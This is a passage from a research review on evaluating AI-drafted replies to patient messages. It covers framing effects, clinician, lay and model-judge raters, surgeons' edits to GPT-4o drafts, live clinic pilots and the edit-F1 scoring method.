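| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Technical, single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
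| Technical, four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |
| Two templates, technical wording | 76.1% | 71.5% | 4.6 points |
| Same two templates, plain wording | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 points |

Negative framing changed the conclusion in about 4 more pairs out of 100. The effect was larger in conversations where the user kept leaning the same way, for example by citing a friend's experience and then announcing a decision. But framing accounts for only a small part of the inconsistency, since the models reached different conclusions nearly a quarter of the time even when asked the identical question twice. Some of those differences may be Gemini's misreadings, but one answer per question is still a noisy sample of what the model would tell patients.

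Plain wording made no significant difference to how consistent the models were. For example, the plain version of "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" was "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" Yun and colleagues suggest that supplying the abstracts may have hidden an effect, because a model that has to search for evidence might find different documents for a plain question. They also compared only the direction of the conclusions. An answer to a plain question could reach the same conclusion in less detail, so the result is compatible with MIRA's finding that simply worded questions got slightly less detailed answers.

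The templates leave out most of what makes patients' messages difficult, such as dialect, spelling errors and emotional language. Some are also unnatural. Few patients would ask "How ineffective is X for Y?", yet that template showed the largest effect. The 4-point figure is good evidence that framing matters, but only a rough estimate of how much it matters in the messages patients send to a clinic.

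### Clinicians as raters

A clinician can rate an answer as a whole or sentence by sentence. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated whether each of the 300 answers was correct, was relevant to the question and communicated risks. Relevance is close to directness, and communicating risks is close to including the conditions that change the advice.

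Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would use every score equally often. Randolph's kappa is therefore higher than ordinary kappa when most answers get the same score, so the two are not comparable.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
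| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence scores. Physicians can check a fact within one sentence, but they need the whole reply to judge whether it answers the question. Agreement on risks was low with both methods, probably because the physicians had to notice what was missing. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks, similar to the lists of conditions that clinicians can write before anyone reads the answers.

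Rating an answer sentence by sentence took about 460 seconds for up to six sentences, compared with 239 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. Rating only three sentences gave similar results and took about as long as rating the whole answer.

The rating method also changed the ranking. When physicians rated whole answers, the physician-written ones scored lowest for correctness, at 0.78 out of 1, against 0.92 and 0.93 for the two models. When rated sentence by sentence, the physician-written answers scored 0.99, slightly ahead of the models. They were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues think raters had confused length with quality. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since the British diabetes study found no such effect of length on overall ratings. Plain, direct answers tend to be short, so an evaluator who cares about correctness should have clinicians check it sentence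 by sentence.

Clinicians can also disagree about which answer is better. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) built a model called MIND from patient leaflets about escitalopram, an antidepressant. Ten psychiatrists compared its answers to 38 questions with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. Their agreement was barely above chance. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the raters put the items in the same order, was 0.110, and ten people scoring at random would average 0.100.

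The exact figure is doubtful because Hish and colleagues report it as highly statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with a value so close to chance. They may have arranged the data in an unusual way. Similar scores may also have contributed to the low value, since the psychiatrists agreed that the answers were safe about 84% of the time for both models, which left few differences to rank.

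The psychiatrists also thought that 84.5% of the questions needed a discussion with the patient's doctor. Clinicians with that view may give credit for "ask your doctor" where a patient would see a deflection. This is another reason to have them apply the four hedging tests rather than rely on their general impression.

### What low agreement does to a ranking of models

Raters can disagree at random or because their tastes differ. Random disagreement makes a ranking less reliable, but collecting more ratings reduces the problem. For example, suppose model A's replies deserve on average 0.2 points more than model B's on a five-point scale. The gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.8, and each rating differs from the deserved score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the chance that A scores higher than B.

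| Raters per answer | 25 questions | 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 86% | 99% |

When the aim is to rank models rather than judge single replies, money is usually better spent on more questions than on more raters. Having one rater score each answer to 100 questions works better than having ten raters score each answer to 25 questions, and it takes 200 ratings instead of 500.

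Soni and Demner-Fushman found the same pattern in real ratings. Medical students rated 2,800 answers from 28 systems, with three students per answer. All three agreed on whether an answer addressed the question (yes, partially or no) only 40.2% of the time. But ranking the systems by one student's rating per answer gave almost the same order as using all three, with a Kendall's tau of 0.96. That figure is somewhat inflated because the single ratings were a subset of the full set, and because the systems varied widely in quality, which made them easier to rank than similar chatbots would be.

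The choice of raters can change which system wins. In Hish and colleagues' study, the four early-career psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT's answers to MIND's 71.7% of the time, the four mid-career psychiatrists 49.3%, and the two late-career psychiatrists 46.1%. ChatGPT won overall with 57.6%, but without the early-career psychiatrists its share would have been about 48%, and MIND would have won narrowly. More questions would make each group's preference clearer, but the winner would still depend on who was on the panel. It therefore makes sense to report each group's scores separately before combining them, although with only ten psychiatrists the career pattern may be due to chance.

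### Patients as raters

Clinicians are sometimes asked to predict what will help a patient, and they can get it wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han et al., 2026), GPT-4o mini summarized the notes on 50 children in a heart intensive care unit. Two pediatric cardiologists and two parents of heart patients read each summary alongside the original note. Neither parent had a medical background, and none of the notes were about their own children.

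On a four-point scale, the parents rated the summaries between 3.25 and 3.36 on three questions about helpfulness. The cardiologists gave the same summaries an average of 2.97 when asked how helpful they would be for a family. The difference was statistically significant, though the analysis didn't account for the same people rating many summaries. The cardiologists considered some summaries unhelpful that the parents found very helpful.

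The parents' ratings have their own weaknesses. The parents rated readability 3.36 out of 4, but the summaries averaged a grade 10.6 reading level, even though the prompt had asked for sixth to eighth grade. Some came from an advocacy group and may have been more familiar with medical language than most parents. Parents can also like a summary that omits something important, and cardiologists are more likely to notice the omission.

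*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split. Five physicians and ten lay people rated three chatbots' answers to 30 posts from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, but the lay raters gave all three similarly good marks. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians rated more complete and accurate tended to be harder for the lay raters to understand. An evaluator who relied only on physicians could therefore choose answers that patients find harder to follow. The lay raters were young (about 25 on average) and all had or were studying for a degree, so people with low health literacy might struggle even more.

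Clinicians cannot stand in for patients when rating clarity, mainly because they already know what the text means. A clinician who reads "Report diminished acuity the same day" understands it at once and may not notice that "acuity" could confuse a patient. Clinicians also fill in missing steps without thinking, such as which number to call. In the radiation oncology study, they didn't agree much with each other about clarity either.

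The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians can stand in for patients as raters. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users rated the same answers, and both generally preferred the models' answers to those written by therapists. Clinicians may be able to predict which of two sources patients will prefer when the gap is large, but that doesn't mean they can tell whether patients will understand a particular reply. Patients' own ratings aren't enough for that either, because people can find a text easy and still misunderstand it. A test should ask patients what they would do after reading the reply.

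### Model judges

A model judge could save most of this effort if it found the same faults as a clinician. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for completeness, meaning whether an answer includes everything a patient needs to make a safe decision. It used three models as judges (Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) with three kinds of rubric. The answers came from HealthBench, a large set of invented health conversations, and MedExpert, 108 questions that clinicians wrote about pregnancy and young adults' mental health.

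AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, apart from one test that DeLucia and colleagues excluded as circular. A clinic using these judges as a filter would have to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly made the judges call more answers incomplete and did little to improve their ability to tell which ones were.

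When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they gave the same reason only 24.6% of the time. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% of cases and were entirely different in 30.2%. In one example, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead cited missing warning signs for stopping exercise and a missing list of high-risk conditions. A developer who fixed only the problems the judge cited would have left out the warning the clinician wanted.

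Most of the judges' false alarms were about details the clinicians considered optional. When the judges missed an incomplete answer, they usually showed no sign of noticing the omission.

These results are slightly weaker evidence against model judges than they appear. DeLucia and colleagues don't report how often two clinicians would name the same omission, and the low agreement on risks in CQA-Eval suggests they may not do so often. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 labeled answers as complete or incomplete by checking them against clinicians' criteria, so part of the disagreement is between two models. The judges were also older or smaller models, and the strongest current ones may do better.

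The excluded test suggests that judges work better with criteria written by clinicians. When the judges had these criteria for each HealthBench question, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The test was circular, since GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to set the verdicts counted as correct, but it shows that different models apply a given list in much the same way. On MedExpert, where the judges had to write their own criteria, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. MIRA's judge, which had checklists from medically trained people, also agreed well with human raters on actionability. Clinicians should therefore decide what an answer must contain, and the judge should only check whether it is there.

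LLM judges can do better on other qualities. In Bologna and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. But an automated score can also favor one system without good reason. Hish and colleagues' automated rubric put MIND ahead of ChatGPT on all six qualities, including clarity, while the psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT overall. MIND's answers were nearly twice as long and had an average reading level of grade 11.2, against 8.8 for ChatGPT. The researchers dropped clarity from the psychiatrists' survey to keep it short, so there are no human ratings to support the rubric's clarity scores.

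Soni and Demner-Fushman tested a cheaper kind of automatic scoring, which measures how similar an answer is to a reference text. Their best measure, BERTScore, compares the meanings of the words in the two texts. With clinician-written answers as the reference, its ranking of the 28 systems had a tau of 0.56 with the students' ranking on whether the systems answered the question, so the two rankings put about 78 of every 100 pairs of systems in the same order.

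Changing the reference to the relevant sentences of the hospital record plus the patient's question made BERTScore's correlation with the students' ranking negative. Many of the worst answers restated the record without answering the question, which this kind of scoring rewards. A clinic could make the same mistake by scoring draft replies on how closely they match the chart. The measures were also more reliable for ranking systems than for judging single answers, so they are unsuitable for deciding whether to send a particular reply.

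### What people do with the answer

All these methods score the text, whereas Bean and colleagues tested what people decided after using a chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice.

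When given the scenarios directly, the models chose the right action 56.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models.

The table shows where the relevant conditions were lost.

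| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came largely from missing information. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second loss came after the model had named the right condition, as people were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions that participants listed at the end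 were correct.

An answer that lists several possibilities without indicating which one should guide the decision can look thorough to a clinician but leave the patient unsure what to do. Bean and colleagues didn't score the chatbots' messages for directness or actionability, so we don't know how much clearer answers would have helped.

Tests without human participants didn't predict these results well. The models nearly always scored higher on medical exam questions about the same conditions than participants did when using the models, and in several cases an exam score above 80% corresponded to a human score below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did. Their results correlated only weakly with real people's across scenarios, so simulated patients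 are a poor substitute for lay readers.

The study is also limited because participants only imagined the symptoms, so they weren't frightened or in pain, and only reported what they would do. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions before they answer. The size of the gap has probably changed, but its causes (people leave out facts and struggle to choose between suggestions) seem likely to persist to some degree.

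### A worked design with 100 questions

Suppose a clinic wants to compare its current prompt for drafting replies with a new one. A reasonable set of 100 questions would have:

- 60 recent portal messages, with names removed, sampled at random within types such as symptoms, medicines, test results and activity after surgery.
- 20 forum posts, each with a short invented record, to bring in people who don't write to the clinic.
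- 20 questions written by clinicians to cover what a small sample would miss, such as an emergency mentioned in passing, a missing fact or a false belief.

The drafting tool answers each question once with each prompt, which gives 200 drafts. For 20 of the portal messages, someone also writes a version with the opposite framing. The tool answers both versions, then answers the original again, and a clinician checks whether the advice changes. Twenty messages are too few to measure a 4-point effect but enough to find examples worth fixing.

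Before anyone sees a draft, two clinicians write the checklist for each question and resolve any disagreements about it. The raters, who don't know which prompt produced which draft, then divide the work as follows.

| What they rate | Who | Raters per draft | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain language | Lay readers | 3 | Rate the whole draft, then write what they would do and by when |
| Directness and deflection | Clinicians | 2 | Whole draft, against the patient's own words |
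| Hedging | Clinicians | 2 | Apply the four tests to each hedge |
| Actionability and missing conditions | Clinicians | 2 | Whole draft, against the checklist |
| Factual errors | Clinician | 1 | Sentence by sentence |

A third clinician rates any draft where the first two differ by two points or more, or disagree about an urgent symptom. Bologna and colleagues recorded a time of four minutes per whole answer. At that rate, having two clinicians rate each draft would take about 27 hours in total, or four and a half hours each for a panel of six. Applying the hedging tests, checking facts and writing the checklists would take additional time.

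Sixty people could each read ten drafts to provide the 600 lay readings. Nobody should see both drafts for the same question, and the group should include people with low health literacy. A clinician marks each reader's plan against the checklist. With 300 readings per prompt, the clinic would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 71% in correct plans if every reading were independent. Because each person reads ten drafts, the readings aren't independent, and the smallest rise the clinic could detect with that probability is larger. For a patient-facing chatbot, it would be better to give the readers a scenario and let them type their own messages, as Bean and colleagues did.

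The model judge scores the same 200 drafts with the same checklists. The clinic can check the judge in four steps before using it on more messages.

1. Adjust the judge's prompt on 40 of the questions and test it on the other 60. Split by question, so that two drafts answering the same message never fall on both sides.
2. On the 120 test drafts, compare the judge's agreement with each clinician to the clinicians' agreement with each other, separately for each quality. If exact agreement is 80%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Check too that the judge is no more lenient toward one prompt than the clinicians are.
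3. Whenever the judge marks a draft as incomplete, have a clinician record whether the judge's reason is one the clinicians gave. Matching scores with different reasons shouldn't count as success.
4. Take 20 good drafts and delete one condition from each, such as the advice to call if the eye hurts. The judge should lower the score and name the missing condition. Asking it to score the same draft twice isn't a useful check, since the hedging judges almost never changed their verdicts on a repeated request.

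The judge can then take over rating any quality on which its ratings match the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians' ratings match each other, but only to compare prompts. Clinicians should keep checking drafts that involve an urgent symptom, and lay readers should keep testing whether the language is plain, because agreement with clinicians doesn't show that patients understand the text.

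## What clinicians change in drafted replies

A clinician's edits to a draft reply are evidence of what the clinician thought was wrong with it. If clinicians mostly make drafts plainer, more direct, less padded and easier to act on, that is a reason to score replies on those qualities. The most detailed evidence comes from *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), which categorizes the changes eye surgeons made to model-written answers about cataract surgery.

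### Nine surgeons and 144 questions

The study took place in June and July 2025 at two branches of Sankara Eye Hospital in India. Nine surgeons answered 144 common questions from a chatbot for cataract patients, with three surgeons answering each question. One wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and the third could change a GPT-4o draft only by telling the model what to revise. This produced 432 answers. Surgeons who hadn't worked on a question then rated the answers to it without knowing which method had produced them.

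| | Writing from scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts the surgeon changed | – | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Average length of the final answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
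| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Surgeons directly edited 34 of the 144 drafts, shortening them from an average of 356 characters to 264, or by about a quarter. They left the other 110 alone, so the average length of all 144 fell by only about 6%. The edited answers were still about three times as long as those surgeons wrote from scratch, which were slightly shorter than answer B.

The surgeons changed 85 answers (34 + 51), but the paper reports "84 corrections" and sorts them into 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or vague content and 9 rewordings, which add up to 142. The 84 is probably a slight miscount of the edited answers, and the 142 a count of separate changes, or about 1.7 per edited answer. The 63 deletions therefore don't mean that surgeons shortened 63 answers.

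The method of editing also seems to have affected what the surgeons changed. When they edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions but added new content to only 14 answers. If the totals use the same categories, they made about 24 deletions and 29 additions when they instructed the model instead. Consistent with this, one surgeon said that shortening a long draft took a separate instruction for each point, while another found adding a point easy because the model fitted the new sentence in. A clinic that wants shorter replies may therefore get them more easily if clinicians edit the drafts themselves.

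### How the edits relate to the four qualities

Sharma and colleagues didn't score the answers for plain language, directness, hedging or actionability. The third column below is an interpretation of their categories.

| Edit | Number | Quality it mostly serves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 63 (44%) | Directness, less needless hedging | Cutting "consult your doctor" from the end |
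| Addition | 43 (30%) | Actionability | Adding "Avoid sunlight and dusty environments" |
| Correction | 27 (19%) | Often none of the four, since the fault was factual | Changing "No" to "Yes" |
| Rewording | 9 (6%) | Plain language | Asking for bullet points |

The deletions are the clearest evidence in favor of directness. One surgeon complained that the model gives the same "no" to a question about swimming, but at great length, and wanted a definite answer such as "no, not for the first month", which is how answer B begins. The surgeon also said that a plain "no" would do in person. There the patient can immediately ask "For how long?", but after a message they would have to write again.

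Deletions can also remove something useful. One surgeon cut the sentence "Also, medications used during surgery might cause drowsiness." It is padding in a reply about pain, but it would explain the answer to a patient asking whether they can drive home, and cutting it there would be underinformative simplification.

Sharma and colleagues report that the surgeons described the drafts as too cautious and "almost universally" removed closing lines such as "consult your doctor", which agrees with the hedging tests. The paper doesn't give the number of drafts that had such a line. The surgeons left 203 of the 288 drafts untouched, so either few of those had one or "almost universally" applies only to the drafts they edited. One of the final answers was still a deflection. The question was whether a patient can take their regular blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, and the answer was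 "Follow your doctor's instructions carefully to ensure a safe and successful procedure." The raters gave it a low score for completeness.

Surgeons sometimes added vague caution of their own. One told the model to advise against cooking in the first week, which is a clear instruction with a time limit, and then to add that "if required, cooking can be done, but it's important to be careful". The patient can't tell what being careful involves (perhaps avoiding steam or hot oil), so the added sentence fails the hedging tests.

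Many of the additions made the replies more actionable by giving practical advice the drafts had left out. The surgeons edited least often for plain language, although they called the drafts formal and textbook-like, and one reported changing even good drafts to sound more natural. Direct editing sometimes made the language worse. Nine directly edited answers, by six different surgeons, had informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation, while none of the answers produced by instructing the model did.

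Two common reasons for editing fall outside the four qualities. One is factual error. Asked "Do they put a needle in your eye during cataract surgery?", GPT-4o answered no, and a surgeon changed this to yes, for some steps. Another surgeon, given the same draft, told the model to remove the first sentence, which removed the error but also the direct answer. In another draft, the model advised six hours of fasting before surgery, which suits a general anesthetic. Cataract patients usually have a local one, and the surgeon said two hours is enough.

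The other reason is local adaptation, which Sharma and colleagues found in all four kinds of edit. Surgeons changed dollars to rupees and replaced "ECCE", the abbreviation for one kind of cataract operation, with "SICS", which their patients were more likely to have heard. A readability formula would score the two versions the same. One surgeon pointed out that the right answer about swimming depends on where the patient lives, because a city patient swims in a pool while a rural patient may swim in a borewell.

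The prompt for the drafts didn't mention India, so a better prompt would probably have prevented some of these edits. The share of edits that were local adaptations is therefore a poor guide to what another clinic would see, though most clinics will have some rules that a general model doesn't know.

### Drafts the surgeons left alone

The surgeons' own accounts show that they disagreed with parts of some of the 203 drafts they left unchanged. One surgeon tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair but left in advice to wait one week, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Another surgeon did edit time limits that differed from their own. Both cases concerned instructions that a patient would act on.

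This is a mild form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The surgeon noticed the difference and decided it wasn't worth the effort. A second surgeon worried that reading the model's answers gradually changes what doctors believe.

The timings suggest that surgeons checked the drafts only briefly. The averages in the table imply that in direct editing they spent an average of about 21 seconds on drafts they left unchanged. A 356-character draft is about 60 words and takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so they had time to read the question and the draft once but little more. Nearly all the time saved by direct editing came from these unchanged drafts, because surgeons who edited a draft took 50 seconds, about as long as writing an answer from scratch.

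In a separate experiment, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 draft replies to patient messages, four of which had factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. Four faulty drafts are too few to estimate how often errors get through in a real clinic, but doctors can clearly approve a draft with a serious fault in it. If they miss errors that could harm a patient, they probably also leave in many long sentences and needless warnings.

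### Why the longer answers got higher marks

The surgeons said shorter answers are better, but in blinded ratings they favored the long ones. Both methods that used a draft, direct editing and instructing the model, produced answers that scored significantly higher on accuracy, completeness and safety than answers written from scratch. The raters considered 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch harmful (10%), compared with 7 from direct editing and 5 from instructing the model.

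Some of this is a flaw in the comparison. The surgeons each typed answers to 16 questions from memory, and several worried about forgetting something. A busy person types ninety characters but may say more to a patient in the room. Longer answers also tend, by definition, to be more complete.

But the ratings for accuracy and harm suggest that very short answers can be inaccurate or harmful. One harmful answer was "Complete bed rest is not recommended. You can resume your daily activities." It is plain and direct, and it tells the patient what to do. The raters probably marked it down because it sets no limits on those activities, so a patient could take it as permission to lift heavy shopping or swim. The checklist for this question would have to include the limits.

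The study can't show whether editing improved the drafts, because the published results compare the three methods, and most answers in the two drafting methods were unedited GPT-4o text. Testing this would require comparing ratings of the 85 edited answers with ratings of their original drafts. Raters might have preferred some of the originals, since they rated longer answers higher in the rest of the study.

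No patients rated anything. The claim that patients want short, definite answers comes from the surgeons, who all work for one hospital group in Indian cities.

### Drafts in live clinics

In a live clinic, clinicians are replying to real patients, can see the record, and can ignore the draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted the replies through Epic's software, and the clinicians sent 919 messages.

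Clinicians started from the draft in 529 cases (58%). They kept a meaningful part of it, with at least 10% of the words matching, in only 227 cases, about a quarter of all replies. The table gives median lengths.

| How the clinician replied | Messages | Words in the draft | Words in the sent reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started with a blank reply | 390 | 49 | 34 |
| Started with the draft but kept under 10% | 302 | 50 | 37 |
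| Started with the draft and kept 10% or more | 227 | 53 | 54 |

Replies stayed about as long as the draft when clinicians kept it, and were about 35 words long when they discarded it. Clinicians may have kept drafts mainly for questions that needed a longer reply, so the table doesn't prove that drafts make replies longer. The median time to reply was almost the same for a blank reply (157 seconds) as for a draft that the clinician mostly kept (153 seconds), because reading the draft took up the time saved on typing.

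In one published example, translated from Dutch, the doctor's reply was more actionable than the draft but less direct. The patient had had norovirus, a stomach infection, and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft explained that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending the sample after that. The doctor's reply was about twice as long (80 words against 38 in translation). It opened with sympathy, told the patient to wait four weeks, and explained what would happen if the result was high. The advice came after 35 words, compared with 19 in the draft, and the doctor added the name of the test, calprotectin, without explaining it.

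An older study provides better evidence on length. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues gave 52 primary care physicians in San Diego access to drafts in 2023, with randomized start dates, and compared them with 70 colleagues without access. Across 10,679 replies, access was associated with 17.9% longer replies (95% interval 10.1 to 26.2) and 21.8% more time spent reading. Time spent replying didn't change significantly.

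In one often-quoted example, a physician cut a drafted reply to a patient with knee and elbow pain from 103 words to 59. The draft said that it "may be necessary to consider" an X-ray or physical therapy and invited the patient to book another appointment with any further concerns. The physician kept the opening line about the knee, told the patient that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been a fall or an impact, and asked them to keep their appointment for an examination first. These changes replaced a vague "may" with a condition the patient can check and gave a reason for the visit. The physician also dropped the draft's explanation of where to find test results, which the patient may have asked about.

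In another example, the physician's edits lengthened the reply from 160 words to 173. The physician kept the pleasantries, but said that more lab tests were probably not needed instead of promising to check, and asked whether the patient was comfortable with the high dose instead of offering to write a prescription.

Clinicians shorten drafts, but the replies they send can still be longer than those they would have written alone. In the cataract study, for example, surgeons' edits shortened the answers from 356 characters to 264, but the surgeons wrote only 90 characters when they had no draft. An evaluator who counts only the deletions would conclude that the replies are concise, even though patients may have more to read than before.

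The effect of editing on length also varies between studies. *Poetic or Prosaic?* followed 30 US primary care physicians from September 2023 to August 2024. They used 2,264 (11%) of the 21,073 drafts the software showed them, and used drafts less often over time. The final messages were longer, but also more readable on Flesch Reading Ease. In the Dutch study the typical length hardly changed, and in the cataract study it fell. This may be because a surgeon answering a general question has little to add, whereas a physician with the patient's record can add a date, a dose or a test result.

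### Drafts that clinicians choose to use

Most drafts in live clinics never reach the editing stage, so looking only at edits would miss the ones clinicians considered too poor to use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 US studies, seven of them in live clinics. Average use in the live pilots was no higher than 20%, although it reached 35.8% in one pilot at a follow-up that included nurses. In the same pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

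In the cataract study, by contrast, surgeons left 70% of drafts unchanged. The questions were general and had standard answers, the surgeons weren't sending their replies to anyone, and they could ignore a draft only by deleting it all. The live figures are probably a better guide to how much editing a clinic should expect, but the cataract study is better evidence of why clinicians make edits.

The drafts clinicians choose also show what they value. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed ten months of choices by 75 healthcare workers at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, they were more likely to use a draft if it was shorter, more readable and more informative. Physicians preferred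 concise and neutral drafts, and support staff preferred warmer ones. These preferences support plain language and directness, and the preference for informative drafts suggests that clinicians don't want to lose content for the sake of brevity. But the preferences reflect what is convenient to send, and a short draft is also quicker to check.

Drafts can also have problems that a few deletions won't fix. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed 201 drafts written for real primary care messages. Some gave accurate information that didn't suit the patient's situation, asked questions the patient had already answered, or moved on to next steps too soon. A clinician has to replace such a draft, and the record of edits then shows a complete rewrite but not which quality the draft lacked.

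### What patients think of the replies

The four qualities are meant to serve patients, but only five of the 23 studies in Hu and colleagues' review asked patients or other lay people to judge replies. The largest, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee. The researchers wrote three patient messages of low, medium and high seriousness. Physicians answered each one, and GPT-3.5 drafted another answer, which two physicians edited lightly. Respondents preferred the model's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Satisfaction was slightly lower when respondents were told that AI was involved, but it stayed above 75% whether a physician or the model wrote the reply.

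Three messages are few, and people who volunteer for an advisory committee may be more comfortable with long written answers than most patients.

Hu and colleagues summarize a smaller study in which 30 lay people rated replies to 59 patient messages. They were more satisfied with the model's replies than with the clinicians', which were shorter. Satisfaction was associated with length for the clinicians' replies but not for the model's, probably because some of the clinicians' replies were too short to be useful, while the model's were all long enough that extra words made no difference. If so, patients would probably have been happy with the somewhat shorter drafts the surgeons wanted, but not with answers of 90 characters.

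In a study of dermatology messages in the same review, both physicians and non-physicians preferred replies written by physicians. The scoping review by Guo and colleagues found that patients in blinded comparisons often favored model-written replies for empathy and readability, but had mixed views of long or formal ones.

These studies compare the model's replies with the clinicians' own, and none gave patients a draft alongside the version a clinician had edited. That comparison would be easy to run, because any clinic with a drafting tool already has both texts. Half of the patients could read the draft and half the edited reply, and each would write down a plan, as in the 100-question design. Deleting a "consult your doctor" line should not change their plans if the line was padding, but deleting a condition such as when to call should make their plans worse, even if they rate the shorter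 reply as clearer.

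## Whether clinicians' edits can serve as a quality score

Counting the changes clinicians make to drafts before sending them costs a clinic far less than finding raters or readers. If many changes meant a poor draft, the clinic could score thousands of drafts without writing a rubric. The best-developed version of this idea is edit-F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a draft matches the reply a clinician would send.

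### How edit-F1 works

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a January 2026 paper by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth, scores a draft by comparing it with a reply that a clinician wrote to the same message. For each sentence in the clinician's reply, a model judge either copies out the part of the draft that means the same or reports no match. A match counts as content the clinician could keep, and a reply sentence without a match counts as an addition the clinician would have to write. The method then removes the matched text from the draft and counts each remaining sentence as a deletion.

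precision = matches ÷ (matches + deletions)

recall = matches ÷ (matches + additions)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In an invented example, a tool answers the swimming question with the six sentences of answer A, followed by "Do not swim for the first month. Call the clinic the same day if the eye hurts." The surgeon, who hasn't seen this draft, writes "No swimming for the first month. Call us the same day if the eye hurts. Do you have enough drops? Your next check is on the 14th." The draft has eight sentences, the reply has four, and two match. Precision is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50, and edit-F1 is 0.33. Without answer A's six sentences, precision would be 1 and edit-F1 would be 0.67, so the score does penalize padding.

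Seegmiller and colleagues interpret edit-F1 as the share of editing that a draft saves, which is easy to misread because the comparison is with deleting the whole draft and then writing the reply. In the example, that would take 12 changes and the surgeon makes eight (six deletions and two additions), so the draft saves a third of the changes. But a surgeon starting from a blank page would only have to write four sentences. The score also counts deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one, though deleting is usually quicker.

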